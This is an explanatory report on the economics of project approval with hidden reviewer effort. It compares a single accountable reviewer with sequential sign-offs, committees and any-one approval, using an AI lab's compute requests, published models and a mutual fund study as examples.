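# One accountable reviewer or several in sequence: how organisations approve projects when reviewers' effort is hidden

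## The approval problem and the terms used to analyse it

In project approval, an organisation decides whether to commit money, equipment or staff to a proposal. Organisations usually want someone other than the proposer to check it first, but they differ in how many people must agree before work starts. Economists have analysed how many approvals to require since at least the 1980s, mostly for investment projects. The same choice arises wherever many groups share one expensive resource.

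Suppose a research team at an AI laboratory asks for the laboratory's largest computing cluster for eight weeks to train a new model. The work consists of one long training run, which is a single continuous job, followed by a series of shorter jobs. Real projects reach this size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 GPUs (specialised chips). At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

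Approving a project uses up chips that other teams want, as well as money. The research institute Ai2 runs clusters of 88 to 1,024 GPUs for about 150 researchers, whose outstanding requests at any moment add up to two or three times the GPUs available, according to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026). *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Google's AI researchers competing for chips with its search business and its paying cloud customers. One of them, Andrew Dai, left to pursue an idea after concluding that he could not get enough computing power for it at Google. Mistakenly approving a project therefore uses up weeks of computing time that another project needed, while the organisation can lose an idea or a researcher by rejecting one.

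The laboratory could give the decision to a single accountable reviewer, perhaps the head of research, whose approval is enough and who answers for the decision. Or it could ask for three sign-offs in sequence, from an engineer who checks that the code will run at scale, a scientist who checks the research case, and a director who weighs the request against other uses of the cluster. Three reviewers should catch more mistakes than one if they all read the request carefully, but nobody can see whether they do, and each may rely on the reviews that come before or after their own.

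### Four roles

The proposer writes the request and wants the project to go ahead. A reviewer examines the request and approves or refuses it. The final decision-maker has the right to commit the organisation to the project. The executor carries out the project. For a training run, this means starting the job, keeping it running and stopping it if something goes wrong.

One person or team can hold several of these roles. A research team is often both proposer and executor, and a single accountable reviewer is also the final decision-maker. When three reviewers must sign off in sequence, the last one makes the final decision, though either of the others can reject the project earlier.

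Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decision process in a similar way. Their steps are initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which to carry out), implementation, and monitoring (measuring how well decision-makers perform and rewarding them accordingly). They grouped initiation with implementation as "decision management" and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They argued that organisations separate the two when the people who manage a decision bear little of its financial result. Their list has no separate step for examining a proposal before the choice. This report adds one because a reviewer can save effort on the examination without anybody noticing.

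A team that spends the laboratory's computing time fits this description: it gains if the model works, and the laboratory pays for the cluster either way. Under Ai2's old scheduling system, researchers set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every scheduled job was marked "high", so the label carried no information. The researchers may have been honest, since each had good reason to want the job done soon and nothing to gain from a lower rating.

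Fama and Jensen thought that in a small organisation, where one or two people hold most of the relevant knowledge, it is efficient for the same people to both manage and control decisions, provided that they also own most of the gains and losses.

### Arrangements and errors

In sequential review, reviewers examine a project in turn and all of them must approve it. Economists call this a hierarchy, even when no reviewer outranks another. Under any-one approval, which economists call a polyarchy, the project goes ahead as soon as one of several reviewers accepts it, so a team rejected by the first reviewer can try the second.

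A committee of *n* members approves a project when at least *k* of them vote for it. The rule is the same as any-one approval when *k* is 1, and the same as sequential review when *k* equals *n*. Even under the same rule as sequential review, every committee member reads every proposal, while the third reviewer in a sequence sees only those the first two approved, and knows that they approved them.

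Any of these arrangements can lead to wrongful approval of a bad project or wrongful rejection of a good one. A reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*1 and a bad one with probability *p*2, so the probability of wrongly rejecting a good project is 1 − *p*1. A reviewer is of some use as long as *p*1 exceeds *p*2. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that, with equally able reviewers, hierarchies reject more of the good projects and polyarchies accept more of the bad ones.

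In a simple example, half of all proposals are good and half are bad. If launched, a good project gains 1 unit, say a million dollars, and a bad one loses 3. A rejected project gains and loses nothing. A careful reviewer approves 90 per cent of the good projects (*p*1 = 0.9) and 20 per cent of the bad ones (*p*2 = 0.2). A project is worth launching only if the chance that it is good exceeds three in four, so an unread proposal, with a chance of one in two, is not worth launching.

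The example also assumes that reviewers pass on only a yes or a no, without their reasons, that careful reading takes effort, and that two careful reviewers make their mistakes independently. The last assumption is optimistic, because colleagues with similar training will often miss the same flaw. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular laboratory.

### Hidden effort and what it costs to buy

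The 90 and 20 per cent figures hold only if the reviewer does the work. An engineer who spends two days reviewing another team's training code gives up two days of work on her own projects, and the laboratory gets the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard, the problem that arises when a person bears the burden of effort that others benefit from but cannot observe.

The problem is common in office work. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, gives the examples of a junior analyst who screens a project before an investment committee meets, a compliance officer who flags a transaction before the lawyers see it, and a claims adjuster who recommends a settlement to supervisors. In each case, the organisation can easily keep the paperwork but has far more trouble finding out how much effort the first reviewer put in.

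Paying reviewers for their reports does not give them a reason to check. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can earn it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Airport X-ray inspectors and reviewers whose only output is a signature are in the same position, since only they know whether they examined the suitcases or the project.

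The organisation can pay by results instead, but limited liability means that a person's pay cannot fall below some floor, which is zero in the simplest case. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, justify the floor by minimum-wage laws or the worker's limited wealth, and note that the freedom to quit has the same effect. Their model concerns someone who works on a project rather than someone who reviews it, but the same arithmetic applies to a reviewer.

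Suppose careful work costs a worker 1 and raises the chance of a good result from 50 to 70 per cent. A bonus for good results must be at least 5 to make careful work worth doing, because care raises the chance of earning it by only 20 percentage points. With a bonus of 5, a careful worker earns 3.5 on average, which is 2.5 more than the cost of effort. This excess, which the employer must pay to make careful work worthwhile, is called rent. If the employer could fine the worker, a bonus of 2.5 for a good result and a fine of 2.5 for a bad one would give the same incentive with average pay of only 1. Under limited liability the employer cannot impose the fine, so it must pay the rent.

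The required bonus equals the cost of the effort divided by the increase in the chance of a good result. If careful work raised that chance by only 5 percentage points, the bonus would have to be 20. Incentives are therefore expensive when effort has little effect on results, as is often the case for reviewers.

### Why outcomes reveal little about effort

The table compares four possible reviewers for the stream of projects in the example: one who reads carefully, one who rubber-stamps (approves without examining), one who rejects everything unread, and one who tosses a coin. For each reviewer, it gives the share of proposals that end in each outcome the organisation can see.

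| How the reviewer works | Approved, then succeeds | Approved, then fails | Rejected, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Approves everything unread | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything unread | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A successful project is slightly more likely to come from a rubber-stamper than from a careful reviewer, because a rubber-stamper never turns a good project away. A manager who thought the two types equally likely should, after one success, put the chance that the reviewer is careful at 47 per cent. One failure is stronger evidence, and should instead lower that chance from 50 to about 17 per cent. But a careful reviewer also produces one failure in every ten proposals on average, and a laboratory may consider only a few very large runs in a year. After three proposals, one rubber-stamper in eight still has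 no failures, while 27 per cent of careful reviewers have at least one.

Counting rejections exposes the rubber-stamper in time, but it is unlikely to distinguish the coin-tosser from the careful reviewer. The coin-tosser rejects 50 per cent of proposals and the careful reviewer 45 per cent, and few organisations would see enough cases to notice the difference. Their approved projects differ more, since about 18 per cent of the careful reviewer's fail, against half of the coin-tosser's, but an organisation would need to see a number of completed projects to notice this gap.

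An organisation never learns how a rejected project would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company he advised, which made very small loans. The company had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers had accepted, so it could not tell how many of the others would have repaid. He adds that defaults hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicants.

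This biases reviewers towards rejection. A reviewer who rejects every project unread never has a failure to explain, so an organisation that counts only failures would rate that reviewer's record as perfect. The laboratory would lose every good project without knowing which ones they were.

Stopping a project halfway has a similar effect. In Levitt and Snyder's model, a worker who warns that a project is going badly may lead the organisation to cancel it, which removes the result the organisation would have used to judge the worker's effort. An organisation that can commit in advance therefore does better to let some projects continue even when it expects them to lose money, because the extra effort this encourages is worth more than the losses.

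A second or third reviewer makes it even harder to assign credit and blame. When a project fails after three approvals, the laboratory knows that three people signed, but not which of them read the proposal. Where later reviewers can correct the first one's report, the final decision can be good even if the first reviewer contributed nothing to it. According to Ye, the scrutiny that improves the final decision also makes it harder to judge the first reviewer's work.

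In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) deliberately left incentives out of their comparison to show that honest mistakes alone make organisations perform differently. They still expected an organisation's structure to affect which incentives it can offer. Once reviewers choose how hard to work, their approval rates are no longer fixed. In the example, a second reviewer who works as carefully as the first will stop some of the bad projects that the first lets through, but will also turn down some good ones. However, the first may start to skim because someone else will check, and the second may sign because someone already has. Each proposal at the laboratory would then have two signatures but get less reading than when one person was accountable for the decision. An organisation considering another sign-off therefore needs to know when adding a reviewer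 increases total scrutiny.

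## How one, two or more reviews combine errors

Suppose for now that every reviewer reads each proposal with the same care, whatever the others do. A second review then changes the outcome only through how the organisation combines two fallible opinions. Sah and Stiglitz worked out this effect for equally able reviewers who make mistakes independently.

### One reviewer or two

Let *p* be the probability that a reviewer approves a project of a given type. In sequential review, both reviewers approve it with probability *p*². Under any-one approval, the first reviewer approves it with probability *p*. If she refuses, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the second reviewer approves it with probability *p*. The project is therefore approved with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*).

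Because *p* lies between 0 and 1, *p*² is smaller than *p* and *p*(2 − *p*) is larger. A second reviewer in sequence therefore stops more bad projects but also more good ones, while any-one approval lets more of both through. The table applies the formulas to the running example, in which half of all proposals are good, a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 3.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Average value per proposal |
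|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 90% | 20% | 0.15 |
| Two in sequence | 81% | 4% | 0.345 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | −0.045 |

With a single reviewer, the average value of a proposal is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.15. If one unit is a million dollars, adding a second reviewer in sequence raises that average by $195,000. Letting rejected teams try a second reviewer instead lowers it by the same amount, to below zero, so the laboratory would do better to launch nothing.

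The two changes are equal in size because the average of *p*² and *p*(2 − *p*) is exactly *p*, for good and bad projects alike. The value of an arrangement is a weighted sum of its approval rates for good and bad projects, so a single review is always worth the average of the two-person arrangements. If reviews are free, independent and equally good, the better two-person arrangement therefore always does at least as well as a single reviewer. The organisation still has to choose the right arrangement, because the worse one loses as much relative to a single review as the better one gains.

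### Projects on which reviewers disagree

Sah and Stiglitz explain the ranking by imagining that both reviewers read every project. If the reviewers agree, their decision stands under either rule. The rules differ only when the reviewers split, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

In the example, reviewers disagree on 18 per cent of good projects and 32 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, that is 9 good projects and 16 bad ones. Launching all 25 would gain 9 and lose 48, for a net loss of 39, or 0.39 per proposal, which is the difference between the two rules' payoffs of 0.345 and −0.045. A single reviewer launches half of these disputed projects on average, so her payoff is midway between the two.

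Any-one approval is better when disputed projects are worth launching on average. If *a* is the share of good proposals, *G* the gain from a good project and *L* the loss from a bad one, this means that

*a* × *G* × *p*1(1 − *p*1) > (1 − *a*) × *L* × *p*2(1 − *p*2).

If the inequality runs the other way, sequential review is better. The next table changes only the loss from a bad project.

| Loss from a bad project | Single reviewer | Two in sequence | Either of two |
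|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 0.5625 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.385 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.345 | −0.045 |
| 6 | −0.150 | 0.285 | −0.585 |

The ranking reverses when a bad project loses a little more than half of what a good one gains. If the loss is smaller, rejecting a good project costs more than approving a bad one, so a rejected team should get a second review. When a bad project loses 6, a single reviewer's mistakes cost so much that the laboratory would do better to reject everything, but projects are still worth considering with two reviewers in sequence.

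The mix of proposals matters in the same way. With the loss back at 3, any-one approval becomes the better rule only if more than 84 per cent of proposals are good. Sah and Stiglitz show that when the potential gains and losses in the pool balance, as they do here at a loss of 1, the better rule depends only on the reviewers' errors. In the example, reviewers are more likely to approve a bad proposal than to reject a good one, so requiring a second approval works better than letting a second reviewer approve what the first rejected.

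### Longer sequences, committees and the cost of reviewing

With *n* reviewers in sequence, the approval probability is *p* to the power *n*. In the example, a third reviewer raises the value only from 0.345 to 0.3525, and a fourth lowers it to 0.326. After two careful reviewers approve a project, the chance that it is good is 95 per cent. If a third refuses it, that chance falls to 72 per cent, just under the 75 per cent needed to justify a launch. After three approvals and one refusal, the chance is still 92 per cent, so the laboratory should launch the project, but the sequential rule forbids it.

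A committee of four that requires three votes for approval avoids this waste. It would approve 95 per cent of good projects and 3 per cent of bad ones, for a value of 0.433, compared with 0.5 for perfect judgement. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a committee should require more than half of its votes if, as in this example, the average unread proposal loses money and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

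An appeal can also save good projects that a sequence of reviewers would reject. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a project, but a rejected team can take it to a second pair, who must also both approve. This arrangement approves 96 per cent of good projects and 8 per cent of bad ones, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz showed in their earlier paper that an organisation could approach perfect decisions by stacking enough of these arrangements, but the cost of all the reviews prevents this.

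Sequential review reduces that cost because the second reviewer reads only the proposals the first has approved. In the example, two reviewers in sequence carry out an average of 1.55 reviews per proposal, compared with 2 for a committee of two. At a million dollars per unit, a second reviewer in sequence is worth having if a review costs less than about $355,000, and a third if it costs less than about $18,000. Sah and Stiglitz found that, in general, the best number of levels falls as reviews become more expensive or proposals become better.

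If waiting for another review reduces the value of every project that eventually goes ahead, sequences lose the most and committees the least, because committee members read at the same time. In the example, the committee of two needs 0.45 more reviews per proposal than the sequence, but it avoids delaying the 42.5 per cent of proposals that both reviewers approve. The committee is therefore the better choice once the value lost by delaying an approved project is slightly more than the cost of a review.

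### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on reviewers sometimes disagreeing. A second reviewer who always copies the first adds nothing under either rule, and the value stays at 0.15. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, two reviewers in sequence are worth about 0.248, so half the gain is lost. The midpoint result holds at any degree of correlation, because the chance that both approve plus the chance that at least one approves always equals 2*p*.

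The result also depends on which mistakes the reviewers share. Suppose two reviewers with the same training overlook the same flaw, so that they approve exactly the same bad projects, but reject good projects independently, for reasons of taste. In sequence they would approve 81 per cent of the good projects and the same 20 per cent of bad ones as a single reviewer. The value would fall to 0.105, below that of one reviewer, and any-one approval would now be the better rule, at 0.195. A second check is therefore most useful when the second reviewer notices different flaws in bad projects and agrees with the first about what makes a project good.

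Unequal ability causes a similar problem. If the second reviewer approves everything unread, the sequence is worth 0.15, the same as the careful first reviewer alone. If the second reviewer decides by tossing a coin, they reject half of the projects the first approved, regardless of quality, and the value halves to 0.075. The midpoint is now the average of the two reviewers' separate values, so a pair can do worse than its better member under both rules.

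### Standards that suit the arrangement

So far each reviewer has had the same approval rates in every arrangement. In practice, a reviewer forms an impression of a project's quality and approves it if the impression clears some bar, and the best bar depends on who else is reviewing. Koh (1994), in *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, showed that reviewers in sequence should set a lower bar than reviewers under any-one approval. In a sequence, a colleague has already approved the project or will check it again. Under any-one approval, nobody rechecks an approval, and a colleague may already have turned the project down. A reviewer with a lower bar studies the same evidence just as carefully but approves on a less favourable impression.

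To see the effect, suppose that the reviewer in the example can choose between three standards.

| Standard | Good approved | Bad approved | Single reviewer | Two in sequence | Either of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 15% | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | 0.150 | 0.345 | −0.045 |
| Lenient | 95% | 25% | 0.100 | 0.358 | −0.158 |

The middle standard is best for a reviewer who decides alone. Two reviewers in sequence do slightly better with the lenient standard, and letting any one reviewer approve a project becomes profitable only with the strict standard. An organisation that adds a second sign-off but keeps the first reviewer's standard the same will therefore reject more good projects than it needs to.

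Koh also found that when the order of reviewers is fixed, later reviewers should be more lenient than earlier ones. In the example, a project that reaches the second reviewer has an 82 per cent chance of being good, up from 50 per cent at the first review, so the second reviewer should want stronger evidence before refusing it. Putting the strictest reviewer first also saves money, because fewer projects go on to the next review. When approval from any one reviewer is enough, both recommendations reverse.

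Adjusting the bar can even change which arrangement is better. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz worked through a case in which a good project gains as much as a bad one loses and reviewers' errors have a fixed maximum size. They found that any-one approval was better when fewer than half of the proposals were good, whereas fixed approval rates would suggest the opposite. Because errors are limited, a project above a certain score cannot be bad, so both reviewers can set their bar there and approve no bad projects. If half of the good projects clear that bar, one reviewer approves 50 per cent of them and either of two approves 75 per cent. Few real reviewers can rule out bad projects so completely, so the reversal is mainly a warning that the simple ranking assumes fixed standards.

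### Which reviewer should go first

Putting the more accurate reviewer last, as many people would, does not change the errors in a plain accept-or-reject decision, as long as each reviewer would apply the same standard in either position. If one approves a project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, both approve it with probability 0.54, whoever reads first.

The order of reviewers can matter when the organisation has to pick one project out of several, as a laboratory does when five teams want the same eight weeks on its largest cluster. Ficco and Karamychev (2005), in *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures*, studied two reviewers who make this choice in sequence. The first rates every project as high or low and draws up a shortlist. The second rates the shortlisted projects in the same way and chooses the winner. If the second reviewer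 cannot see the first one's ratings, the organisation does better to put the more accurate reviewer first.

Suppose one reviewer rates projects correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and half of the projects are good. A project that the better reviewer rates high and the weaker one rates low has an 86 per cent chance of being good. If the ratings are reversed, the chance is 14 per cent. If the weaker reviewer draws up the shortlist and passes on only the projects he rates high, he rejects some that the better reviewer would have rated high, even though these have an 86 per cent chance of being good. Passing on everything does not solve the problem, because the better reviewer must then choose without knowing the weaker one's ratings. If the better reviewer goes first and shortlists only the projects he rates high, every project on the list has the same first rating,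 so the second reviewer loses nothing by not seeing it.

If the reviewers share their ratings, the order again makes no difference. An organisation can therefore solve the problem without changing the order if reviewers pass on a written assessment along with their signature. Ficco and Karamychev also left out the cost of reviewing. An accurate reviewer usually costs more, and a later reviewer sees fewer projects, so an organisation may still have good reason to put its most accurate reviewer last.

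### Extra stages when the number of places is fixed

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a second review reduces the share of proposals that go ahead, from 55 to 42.5 per cent in the example. If an organisation with a fixed number of places to fill adds a review stage, it must lower the standard at the earlier stage, or some places will stay empty.

In *Dynamic screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) showed that an extra stage can make the selection worse, even if the new test is more accurate than the old one. In their example, candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are places for 5 per cent of them. A first test measures each value with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. The organisation can take the top 5 per cent on this test, or it can send the top 10 per cent to a second test, with an error of up to 0.2, and take the better half.

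The two-stage process selects candidates with a slightly lower average value than the one-stage process, about 0.922 against 0.925, despite using a second test. To fill the places, the first stage must admit candidates whom the one-stage process would exclude. True values in this narrow group of strong candidates differ little compared with the errors of the second test, so much of the final choice depends on luck. With places for only 3 per cent and a second test for 6 per cent, the one-stage process is better in a stronger sense, since its selected candidates are at least as likely as those from the two-stage process to exceed any given value.

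The result depends on how selective the organisation is. When it accepts more than 70 per cent of candidates, the same two-stage process does better than one stage. Lagziel and Lehrer also proved that a process with very many stages, each removing only a few of the weakest candidates, selects almost perfectly. An organisation that would benefit from many such stages may therefore still make worse selections if it adds only one.

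The process throws away the first score once a candidate has passed. An organisation that kept both scores and weighed them together could not do worse by adding a test, because it could always ignore the new result. Much of the hidden harm from adding a test therefore comes from reducing each review to a yes or a no, as many sign-off procedures do.

### A test on mutual funds

Testing these predictions requires the outcomes of rejected projects, which are usually unknown but are available for mutual funds. Funds must report their shareholdings every quarter, and market prices show how the shares they did not buy performed. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used these data for what he describes as the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, covering 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007.

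Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to work out how each fund made decisions. Of the funds, 324 had a single manager. In 233, several managers decided together, which he treated as unanimous approval, and in 52, several managers each bought shares independently. A fund made an error of commission, the equivalent of wrongful approval, when it bought a share that then did worse than the average of those it might have bought. It made an error of omission, or wrongful rejection, when it passed over a share that did better than that average. Because the funds differed in market and size, he compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares.

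The errors differed as the model predicts. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 different shares per quarter, compared with 16 for funds that required agreement. After adjusting for size, risk and type of fund, Csaszar found that omission errors were 0.16 points lower and commission errors 0.15 points higher in the funds with independent managers than in those that required agreement, where one point is a standard deviation among the random portfolios. Funds with a single manager fell between the two groups on both errors, but did not differ significantly from the funds that required agreement.

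Structure alone accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in either error. Csaszar expected so small an effect, since share prices are close to unpredictable. When he added the two kinds of error together, the total was about the same for all three groups and no different from that of picking shares at random. Missing a gain of a dollar costs a fund as much as losing a dollar, so neither form of joint decision had an advantage. He suggests this is why more than half of the funds used a single manager, the cheapest arrangement.

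The study therefore supports the model's account of which errors each arrangement produces, but it does not show that a second reviewer makes decisions more valuable. Showing this would require a setting where reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones more reliably and where one kind of error does more harm than the other.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Managers were not randomly assigned to structures, and Csaszar assumed that co-managers decided unanimously unless Morningstar described another procedure. Independent managers often ran separate parts of a portfolio, so they were not necessarily reconsidering shares that a colleague had rejected. However, structure had no significant effect on errors in selling, which further supports his interpretation because fund managers told him that they deliberate over purchases but sell almost automatically. The data do not measure how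 much work each manager put into a purchase, so the study cannot test whether managers who needed a colleague's agreement examined shares less carefully than those who decided alone.

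## Why a second reviewer can reduce the effort of both

A second review helps less if each reviewer relies on the other and reads less carefully. The small model below illustrates how large this effect can be. It is original to this report, not a published result, and it leaves out wrongful rejection to focus on effort.

### A model of diluted effort

A reviewer examines a project and, if it is bad, detects this with probability *e*. She chooses *e* herself, at a cost of *c* × *e*²/2 in time and trouble, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If a bad project passes, she personally loses *L*, perhaps in reputation or promotion prospects. A share *b* of projects are bad. When she decides alone, her expected burden per project is

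*b* × *L* × (1 − *e*) + *c* × *e*²/2.

As *e* rises, she gains at rate *bL* and loses at rate *ce*, so she stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *bL*/*c*. This ratio, *k*, measures the strength of her incentive. It must be below 1, or she would catch every bad project. A bad project passes with probability 1 − *k*.

Suppose that 10 per cent of projects are bad, that passing one costs the reviewer the equivalent of $40,000, and that *c* is $5,000. Then *k* is 0.8. She spends $1,600 worth of time on each project and lets through 20 per cent of the bad ones, the same share as the careful reviewer in the running example.

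Now let two reviewers examine every project independently. Either can stop it, and each still loses the full *L* if a bad project gets past both. The first reviewer's work now prevents a loss only when her colleague has missed the flaw, so her best choice is *e*1 = *k*(1 − *e*2). The second reviewer's best choice has the same form. Only one pair of choices satisfies both equations, with each reviewer at

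*e* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

A bad project then passes both reviewers with probability 1/(1 + *k*)². At *k* = 0.8, each reviewer detects 44 per cent of bad projects, compared with 80 per cent for the lone reviewer, and 31 per cent get through instead of 20. If both had worked as hard as the lone reviewer, only 4 per cent would have passed. Together, the two spend $988 worth of time per project, 38 per cent less than the lone reviewer did.

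The table shows the share of bad projects that pass. In the last column, the reviewers split the blame, so each loses only half of *L*.

| *k* | One reviewer | Two, each losing *L* | Two, each losing *L*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 51% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 39% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 31% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 28% | 48% |

Two reviewers who each lose *L* let more bad projects through than one does when 1/(1 + *k*)² > 1 − *k*, which simplifies to *k*² + *k* > 1, or *k* above about 0.618. Adding a second reviewer therefore helps when a lone reviewer would be careless and does harm when she would be thorough. As *k* approaches 1, a lone reviewer catches nearly every bad project, while two reviewers each catch about half and together let about a quarter through.

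If the reviewers split the blame, *k*/2 replaces *k* in the formula, and the chance that a bad project passes becomes 4/(2 + *k*)². This is larger than 1 − *k* for every positive *k*, so two reviewers who share the blame let through more bad projects than one who bears all of it.

In the running example, two reviewers can each be somewhat less careful than a single careful reviewer and still be worth more together. If both still approve 90 per cent of good projects, this holds as long as each lets through less than 41 per cent of bad ones, compared with the single reviewer's 20 per cent. In the model at *k* = 0.8, each lets through 56 per cent, which is above that limit.

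The model assumes that reviewers understand how far they can rely on each other, which matters in practice. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien found that people reduced their effort when they clearly saw how to game the arrangement.

### When the second reviewer sees only what the first has passed

In sequential review, if good projects always pass, the share of bad ones among those that reach the second reviewer is *b*(1 − *e*1)/(1 − *be*1), and his best choice becomes

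*e*2 = *k*(1 − *e*1)/(1 − *be*1).

The first reviewer's choice is still *e*1 = *k*(1 − *e*2). The only new term is the divisor, 1 − *be*1, which is the share of all projects that the first reviewer sends to the second. When bad projects are rare, she sends on almost everything, so the divisor is close to 1 and the result is nearly the same as before. If 10 per cent of projects are bad and *k* is 0.8, the first reviewer detects 40 per cent of the bad projects, the second detects half of those that reach him, and 30 per cent get past both.

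When bad projects are common, the work shifts towards the second reviewer. If half of all projects are bad, as in the running example, the second reviewer has fewer projects to read and more reason to read each one well. He detects 68 per cent of the bad projects he sees, and the first reviewer, expecting this, detects only 25 per cent. Together they let through 24 per cent of the bad projects, which is better than 31 per cent but still worse than a lone reviewer's 20 per cent. The value of *k* above which two reviewers do worse than one rises from 0.618 to about 0.71.

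### Sharing a loss among a team

The split-blame case is an example of a problem that Holmström analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When nobody can observe each member's effort, a group can base rewards only on its joint result. A member who receives half of that result will work until an extra hour costs her half of what it produces, although the group would gain if she continued until it cost the full amount. For everyone to work efficiently, each member must gain or lose the full value of what she adds, but shares of one result cannot add up to more than the whole.

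Holmström's solution is a contract under which the members' rewards and penalties do not add up to the result, so somebody outside the team absorbs the difference. Two reviewers who each lose the whole of *L* are under such a contract, since together they lose 2*L* on one bad project. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that this solution is not generally available when members dislike risk. He shows that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one after a bad result, can then achieve efficient effort in more cases than any other contract whose payments add up to the result.

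Holmström's argument also changes how to interpret the 31 per cent. If the organisation loses exactly *L* from a bad project, the two reviewers' reduced effort is efficient. They let more bad projects through, but the time they save is worth more than the organisation loses from the extra errors. However, an organisation usually loses far more from a failed project than any reviewer does. At *k* = 0.8, a single reviewer is the better choice once the organisation's loss exceeds about 1.4 times each reviewer's personal loss, even after counting the reviewers' time. When a failed training run cost millions and the director loses some standing, the ratio is well above 1.4.

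### Larger groups

Adding still more reviewers helps only slowly. With *k* at 0.8 and every reviewer losing the full *L*, three let through 28 per cent of bad projects and four let through 26 per cent. It takes eight reviewers to do better than one. Adding reviewers eventually works because, in the model, the first few minutes of checking are almost no burden and still catch something. *Decision-making in Committees*, a survey by Li and Suen (2009), reports a similar result by Martinelli for elections, in which a large group of barely informed voters can still decide well if learning a little takes almost no effort.

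The first few minutes of a review are often not useful, because a reviewer must read the whole proposal before noticing anything. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, studied this case for juries and showed that each juror has less reason to pay attention as the jury grows, so a larger jury may decide worse. American judges had argued that juries of six were inferior to juries of twelve. Condorcet's jury theorem supports their view, since it holds that a larger group of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more likely to reach the correct decision. But the theorem assumes that jurors know as much in a large jury as in a small one.

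Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, worked through a numerical example in which half of all defendants are guilty. A juror who listens attentively forms the right opinion 75 per cent of the time, and she values being spared that effort at a tenth of what she values a correct verdict. The jurors who listened vote, the majority decides, and a coin toss breaks ties. A lone juror always listens, so she is right 75 per cent of the time. With more jurors, each listens only some of the time, at a rate that leaves the others indifferent between listening and not.

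With two jurors, each listens 60 per cent of the time and the verdict is right in 71 per cent of cases. With twelve, the formulas imply that each listens about 10 per cent of the time, the verdict is right in about 69 per cent of cases, and nobody listens in 29 per cent of trials. If all twelve listened, they would almost always reach the right verdict.

The results depend on what is assumed to happen when no juror listens. Mukhopadhaya assumed that such a jury gets no benefit, as if it were certain to be wrong, which gives jurors a stronger reason to listen. Under that assumption, Bag and colleagues found that accuracy peaks with three jurors, at about 78 per cent. They considered it more plausible that an inattentive jury is right half the time, in which case one juror is best. When they also counted the effort of listening, a single juror gave the highest net benefit under either assumption.

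They also found a more favourable possibility for large juries. The jurors may come to understand that only some of them will ever listen. The listeners then behave like a smaller jury, and adding more non-listeners changes nothing. Twelve jurors with one known listener are right 75 per cent of the time, the same as a single juror. An organisation that requires several signatures on a form may end up in the same position without planning it, and will do no worse than with a single reviewer as long as everyone agrees on who does the reading.

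Small differences in effort can matter a great deal. In the same example, if the effort of listening were 0.09 instead of 0.1, three jurors who all listened would have no reason to stop, and they would be right 84 per cent of the time. Li and Suen describe a more general result by Koriyama and Szentes, in which every member gathers evidence up to some maximum group size, and the best group is either that size or one person larger. Koriyama and Szentes add that the loss from making the group too large is fairly small. For an organisation with a serious free-riding problem, the maximum size may be one person.

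### Rules that give reviewers a reason to work

An organisation that cannot observe effort can still choose how votes or evidence lead to a decision. Sequential review requires unanimity for approval. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) studied which voting rule and group size work best when members with identical aims gather costly information before voting. He found that, whatever the information costs and whatever the members' preferences, requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough. A long chain of required sign-offs is therefore hard to defend when each reviewer has only a vague impression of the project.

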